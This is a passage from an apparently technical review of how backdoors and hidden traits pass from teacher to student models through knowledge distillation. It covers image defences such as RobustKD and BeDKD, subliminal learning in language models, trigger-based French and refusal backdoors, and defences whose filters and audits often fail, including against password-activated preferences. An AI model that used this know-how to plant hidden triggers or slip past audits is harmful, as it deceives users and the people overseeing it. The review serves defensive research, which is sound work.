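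Training a new, small student on Tiny ImageNet and training a partly reset copy on patches of one photograph would separate these explanations, but no known study has done either. For now, the best-supported explanation is that some images resemble some triggers. The effects of the starting weights and the augmentation are plausible but untested. On this evidence, a large and varied collection of ordinary photographs is the safest choice for a user who has to rely on unrelated images.

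### Changing the features the student copies

With clean, labelled images of the task, a user can remove the backdoor and shrink the model in one run. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose RobustKD, a method for doing this. They describe their work as the first to define distillation that both compresses a model and resists backdoors, but ABD did both a year earlier without task data.

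RobustKD is a form of feature-based distillation. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that the activations of the inner layers varied at least 30% more in backdoored models than in clean ones, presumably because a few respond very strongly. They therefore add a learned correction to the teacher's features before the student copies them:

$$F_t' = F_t + p\,m$$

The original features are $F_t$, the correction is $p$, and the number $m$ sets its strength. The paper calls the correction a mask, but it does not switch any features off. Training adjusts it to lower

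$$L_t = -\sum_i y_i \log B(F_t') + \text{Var}(F_t')$$

where $y$ is the true label and $B$ is the output of the teacher's final layer. The second term reduces the variance of the features, and the first keeps them useful for classification. Four features of 0, 0, 0 and 8 have a variance of 12, for example. Adding 1, 1, 1 and −3 turns them into 1, 1, 1 and 5, which have the same mean but a variance of only 3. The large value still stands out, but less than before.

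The experiments used two attacks designed to survive distillation or fine-tuning. CKD forces chosen neurons in the teacher to a fixed value when the trigger is present, and the latent backdoor attack ties the trigger to features in the middle layers. On CIFAR-100, with a WRN-28-4 teacher and a WRN-16-2 student, CKD still had an ASR of 90.2% after ordinary feature distillation. RobustKD reduced this to 4.3% but lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 74.6%. In the main tests, across four datasets including ImageNet, the ASR after RobustKD ranged from 0.7% to 10.5%, and accuracy was 0.7 to 6.1 points lower than with ordinary feature distillation.

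The defence was weaker when teacher and student had similar architectures, with an ASR of up to 13.3%. An attacker who knows the method can also train the teacher to keep the variance of its features low. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested this attack against CKD, the ASR rose to between 12.9% and 19.4%.

A more basic problem is that RobustKD chooses $m$ using the student's ASR, which a real defender cannot compute. The published algorithm computes it after each round and stops when ASR and accuracy have settled. The results may therefore be better than a user could achieve, although tests with other values of $m$ still removed at least 70% of the backdoor.

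The true labels may also account for much of the protection, as they did against BackWeak. Corrections trained with the classification term alone worked well, with an ASR of about 2% in the best case. Chen, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that RobustKD's performance does not extend to distillation from the teacher's outputs, which most data-free methods use.

### Using poisoned examples against the backdoor

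*BeDKD* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) requires more from the user, who must have both the suspect training set and some clean examples. It assumes that the attacker has uploaded a poisoned dataset and the user has trained a model on it. The experiments so far are on text and use BERT, a language model, as a classifier.

BeDKD first looks for poisoned examples in the training set:

1. Copy the poisoned model and train the copy on clean sentences with deliberately wrong labels, while keeping its internal features close to the original's.
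2. Run the suspect training set through both models.
3. Flag the sentences on which their probabilities hardly differ.

The wrong labels disrupt the copy's normal behaviour but leave its response to the trigger mostly unchanged. If the original gives a sentence probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the copy gives 0.10 and 0.90, the mean difference is 0.85, and the sentence is probably clean. If the original gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the copy gives 0.97 and 0.03, the mean difference is 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so BeDKD treats the sentence as poisoned. The search misses about a fifth of the poisoned sentences, but the next stage needs only 32.

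In that stage, a second copy of the poisoned model becomes the student. Training alternates between lowering the distillation loss on clean sentences and raising it on the flagged ones, so the student stays close to the teacher on normal text and moves away from it when the trigger is present.

With 320 clean sentences per class, BeDKD reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 96.0% to 1.8% on SST2, a film-review dataset. Results on two other datasets were similar, and average accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Ordinary distillation on SST2 left an average ASR of 92.9%. This comparison shows that negative examples help, and that resetting weights helps when a defender has only clean examples.

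The clean text need not come from the original task. When Wu and colleagues replaced it on OLID, a collection of offensive posts, the ASR was still only 1.0% with other hate-speech data and 1.5% with text written by GPT-4o. The suspect training set is harder to replace, and someone who downloads only a teacher does not have it. A data-free version of BeDKD would have to find triggered examples among surrogate images, where even ABD's shuffling test is unreliable. BeDKD also returns a model of the original size.

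The accuracy losses below are in percentage points. Each cleaned model's loss is relative to the poisoned model, except for RobustKD, where the baseline is ordinary feature distillation.

| Method | Data needed | Where it acts | Triggers tested | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | None | Tests the teacher before distillation | 21 attacks, including patches, blended images and triggers specific to each image | None, but rejects 2.1% of clean models |
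| CLP | None | Prunes the teacher before distillation | Patches, blended noise, warping, triggers specific to each image | 0.7 on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on Tiny ImageNet |
| Backdoor Cleansing, task images | 2,500 unlabelled images | Distils into a partly reset copy | Patches, blended noise, waves, warping, input-aware triggers | 1.2 on CIFAR-10 |
| Backdoor Cleansing, unrelated images | Unlabelled photographs | Distils into a partly reset copy | The same six attacks | 0.8 to 1.7 with varied photographs, 10.2 with traffic signs |
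| RobustKD | Clean labelled images, and triggered ones for tuning | Changes the teacher's features during distillation | CKD and the latent backdoor attack | 0.7 to 6.1 |
| BeDKD | Suspect training set and about 320 clean examples per class | Distils into a copy of the poisoned model | Words, sentences, syntax and writing style, in text only | 0.1 or less on average |

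## Language models trained on a teacher's text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far. When such a model is distilled without its training data, the teacher can write the new data itself, so no image generator is needed. The user collects prompts, often from a public set, and the teacher writes the responses. The student learns to predict each token of a response, and that token then becomes part of the input for predicting the next one. A poisoned teacher therefore influences both the student's inputs and the answers it learns to predict.

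### Sampled text and token probabilities

In sequence distillation, the student trains only on the teacher's text, so the method works even when the teacher is an online service that returns only text. In logit distillation, the student also learns to match the teacher's token probabilities at every position.

Sequence distillation and logit distillation push the student towards the same probabilities if nobody filters the text and the teacher samples at a temperature of 1, but sampled text gives a much noisier signal. Let $p$ be the teacher's probabilities at one position and $q$ the student's. Sequence distillation draws a token $y$ from $p$ and lowers $-\ln q(y)$. Averaged over many draws, this loss is the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities, which has the same gradient as the KL divergence. Suppose part of a trigger raises the chance that a response starts with "Sorry" from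 0.1% to 0.3%. Logit distillation gives the student the higher figure at every such position. Among 1,000 sampled responses, about three would start with "Sorry" instead of one, which could easily be chance. Among 100,000, about 300 would do so instead of 100, which is a clear difference.

The results from image models apply only partly to language models. Soft labels on unrelated inputs can reveal a backdoor in both. But ordinary language distillation has no adversarial generator like ZSKT's, so attack success rates measured on images do not predict those for text.

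### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through text that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment:

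1. Instruct the teacher to love a particular animal.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
3. Discard every response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same base model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student trained on numbers from an uninstructed teacher.

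The effect appeared again, but unevenly. With Qwen2.5-7B, students trained on numbers from teachers that preferred eagles, pandas or phoenixes named their teacher's animal more often than the control students did, but students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named it less often. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student of a teacher that preferred him. Gemma showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none.

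Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a teacher's number sequences from the control's, but it did barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53.

Skills and habits can also pass from teacher to student this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student scored 26.6%. In another test, a teacher steered to cheat at chess wrote number sequences. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

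#### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. Dubiński and colleagues found the same for letter counting. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes the dependence on a shared base model to meaningless connections that both models inherit from it, such as between an animal and certain numbers. A model with a different base has different connections, so it learns nothing about the animal from the same numbers.

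Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for the case where teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss $L$, which changes its weights by $\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\nabla L(\theta_0)$. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. To a first approximation, the student's step cannot raise $L$.

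For a squared-error distillation loss, the reason is short. Let the matrix $J(x)$ describe how the outputs on input $x$ change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta_T$, and a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\|J(x)\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

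Suppose training changes two of the teacher's weights by 0.3 and 0.1, and the output on the distillation inputs is the first weight minus the second, so the output rises by 0.2. With a step size of 0.5, training the student to match this output changes its weights by 0.1 and −0.1. The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of the two models' weight changes is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. Because this is positive, the student still moves towards the teacher. If the two models start from different weights, $J$ differs between them and the dot product can be negative.

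The theorem covers one small step by each model. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned, particularly once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. The theorem also provides little information about backdoors, because a poisoned teacher's loss is the sum of a clean-task loss and a triggered-task loss, and the theorem limits only that sum. The student could therefore improve on the clean task and learn nothing about the trigger.

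#### Learning digits from noise

A small image experiment by Cloud and colleagues tests the idea over many training steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has ten outputs for the MNIST digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns the digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) stresses, the student never receives a digit, a label or the teacher's digit scores.

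On average, the students classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The spare outputs carry information about digits because they depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs.

Kitkana and Arora also compared the direction in which the student's weights moved with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, but it was positive in 78% of steps. This weak alignment, repeated over many steps, was responsible for the learning. When they removed the shared component at each step, accuracy dropped to 10.1%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

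This mechanism does not explain how backdoors reached the image models that Hong and colleagues trained by data-free distillation, because those students had different architectures from their teachers.

#### Is it an artefact?

A small share of the text seems to matter most for passing a teacher's traits to a student language model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues on divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Excluding these positions from the student's training mostly removed the trait transfer.

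*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the trait to a single direction in the teacher's activations. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect, and adding it to an uninstructed model produced the effect. This account fits preferences better than skills. The best single vector Dubiński and colleagues found for letter counting gave 48.8% accuracy, while their strongest student reached 59.8%.

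In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect is stable. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. A preference for cats passed from teacher to student best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. Both faded at higher ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One set of students named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

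The word "artefact" may be too strong, because the digit experiment uses no LoRA. The dependence on the system prompt is also less reassuring than it seems, since a developer may well train and deploy a model with the same default prompt. But the results do show that success with one animal and one setting is weak evidence of success with another.

### Does a triggered behaviour pass too?

Evidence that a student model can acquire its teacher's preferences from number sequences does not establish that it can acquire a backdoor the same way. A preference, such as one for owls, is present whatever the teacher is writing and can affect every number it produces, whereas a backdoor stays dormant without its trigger.

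Mansurov and colleagues compared how benchmark knowledge and a refusal backdoor pass from teacher to student. They trained one teacher on questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test. A small Qwen student trained only on this teacher's number sequences improved from 50.0% to 56.3% on other questions from the test, while a student trained on a clean teacher's sequences scored 47.4%. On a second benchmark, GPQA, the advantage over the clean teacher's student was only 1.5 points, or three questions. The refusal backdoor did not pass through sampled text. Averaged over four triggers, students trained on text refused 1.7% of triggered requests, compared with 2.2% for the models before this training.

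Students that learned the teacher's probabilities had an average refusal rate of 20.5%. Mansurov and colleagues trained all of these students' weights, so this transfer was not an artefact of LoRA. However, they ran most settings only once.

#### Triggers designed to survive

*Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented ATBA, which adapts ADBA's simulated student to text. It attacks classifiers built on language models, such as those that sort reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The user distils the teacher on clean, labelled texts rather than on text generated by the teacher, and the attacker chooses trigger words from those that occur only in examples of the target class.

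Across five tasks and nine students, the attack success rate was between 60% and almost 100%. With ordinary triggers, the rate fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the student.

These figures probably overstate how much the teacher passed on. A word that occurs only in favourable reviews will push almost any classifier towards "favourable", much as ADBA's trigger caused clean image models to misclassify. Cheng and colleagues report that the trigger still works when the teacher is clean. In one test, the ASR rose from about 50% to 90% as the student relied more on the teacher, which suggests that the trigger words and the poisoned teacher both contributed.

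*Pay Attention to the Triggers* uses a setup closer to how people distil chatbots. The instructions come from public datasets, the teacher writes the responses, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The trigger combines several common words that seldom occur together. The table shows how often, in per cent, students gave the kind of response the attacker chose.

| Teacher → student | Behaviour | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
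|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | Harmful answers | 63.3 | 45.3 |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers | 25.3 | 5.1 |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | Harmful answers | 20.7 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 3B | Answers in French | 49.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B | Answers in French | 62.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | Answers in French | 68.6 | 3.3 |

The trigger made no difference to the Mistral student's harmful answers, so they are not evidence of a backdoor. Both the Mistral and Qwen students had become less safe in general, and the trigger had a smaller additional effect on Qwen. The switch to French is much clearer evidence of a backdoor, and it passed from Llama to Mistral although the two did not share a starting model.

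These datasets did contain parts of the trigger. The researchers removed all instructions containing a trigger word, then gradually put them back. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they restored more of these instructions.

#### Neither the trigger nor the behaviour

Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers then wrote number sequences that contained no names and no French. Students from the same base model learned to match the teachers' probabilities on about 90,000 of these sequences.

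The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. The rate was 20.2% for names that were not in the teachers' training data, so the students had learned something like the general rule. The three students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, all far below their teachers' 95.5%.

A student trained on 4.5 million sequences of sampled text also picked up the backdoor. It first answered a female name in French only after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate was 17.0% near the end of training and 8.5% at the last checkpoint. Mansurov and colleagues found no backdoor in students trained on text, but they used only 3,000 sequences, so their result does not show that more text would be safe. The triggers, behaviours and models also differed, so the amount of data may not be the only reason the results differ.

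Some choices in the French experiment favoured transfer. For the students that learned probabilities, the researchers kept the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher and restricted LoRA to the model's attention layers, which is unusual in practice. The run on sampled text used a different teacher and different LoRA settings, so the fiftyfold difference in data only roughly indicates the advantage of learning from probabilities. Still, the experiment shows that a triggered behaviour can pass through teacher-written data that contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

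### Defences and their measured effect

#### Filtering and diluting the text

Simple filtering is not enough, because students in subliminal learning experiments acquire the teacher's trait even when every mention of it is filtered out. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried much stronger filters in *Phantom Transfer*. They instructed a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary requests. Students still acquired the preference after the filters removed all visible references to the target.

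None of the eleven defences applied to the data consistently stopped the attack. One used a language model, given an exact description of the attack, to look for suspicious answers. Another paraphrased every answer. A classifier trained on labelled samples to recognise the clean data and four kinds of poison was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The filters also failed against a version in which a password activated the preference.

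Diluting the poisoned answers weakened the preference, which depended on their share rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended requests, the student named the target in more than half of the tests, compared with less than a fifth for moderately open-ended requests. A user could reduce the risk by adding trusted text and asking narrower questions, though these figures are for a general preference rather than one activated by a trigger.

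Training the student on text sampled from the teacher, instead of on the teacher's probabilities, is the best-measured protection against triggered behaviour, but the French experiment suggests that it weakens as the amount of text grows.

#### Changing the base model or mixing teachers

Letter counting did not transfer when the student had a different base model from the teacher, but preferences did in Draganov and colleagues' experiments. When a Gemma 3 teacher favoured Ronald Reagan, a Llama student named him in 74% of tests and a Qwen student in 96%. When a teacher favoured Catholicism, the rates were 40% for the Llama student and 12% for the Qwen student. Students of clean teachers scored 0%.

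The text probably explains the difference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between models becomes possible when the prompts cover a broad range of meanings. Answers to ordinary requests can contain faint hints that any model can learn from, whereas number sequences may depend on associations specific to one base model. A preference that persists after the text is paraphrased fits this explanation. The French backdoor that passed from Llama to Mistral also shows that using a different base model does not reliably prevent transfer.

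Mixing teachers should help if most of them are clean, but there is little evidence for this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes consensus decoding, a related method by Narang and colleagues for cases where a user has several datasets for one task and only a minority carry a hidden trait. The method keeps the trait from showing in the output but does not prevent a model from learning it from any one dataset. No known study has measured whether mixing teachers removes a triggered behaviour.

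#### Changing how the student trains

Liminal training penalises the student for moving away from its base model early in training, then gradually relaxes the penalty. Its developers reported that it suppressed subliminal learning in small language models. In the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora found that liminal training lowered accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%, because the student caught up as the penalty faded. Removing the shared component of the gradient worked far better, but to do this a defender must know which trait to look for and have data to measure it.

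#### Testing the student

A test can easily miss what the student has learned. The wolf preference mostly vanished under a different system prompt. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can shift more towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's exact trait may miss the larger change. Exact-match scoring can also miss learned behaviour. Mansurov and colleagues found an ASR of 0.0% in every student when they searched for the teacher's exact refusal sentence, although one student refused 85.5% of triggered requests in its own words.

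Triggered behaviour is even harder to find. The French students behaved normally on every prompt without a female name. If one test prompt in a hundred contained such a name, a tester would need about 1,270 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one French answer. If the trigger were a secret password, ordinary test prompts would never contain it. Draganov and colleagues also tried audits in which other language models question the student or complete suggestive sentences with it. These audits sometimes detected the hidden preference, but they did worse when it required a password.
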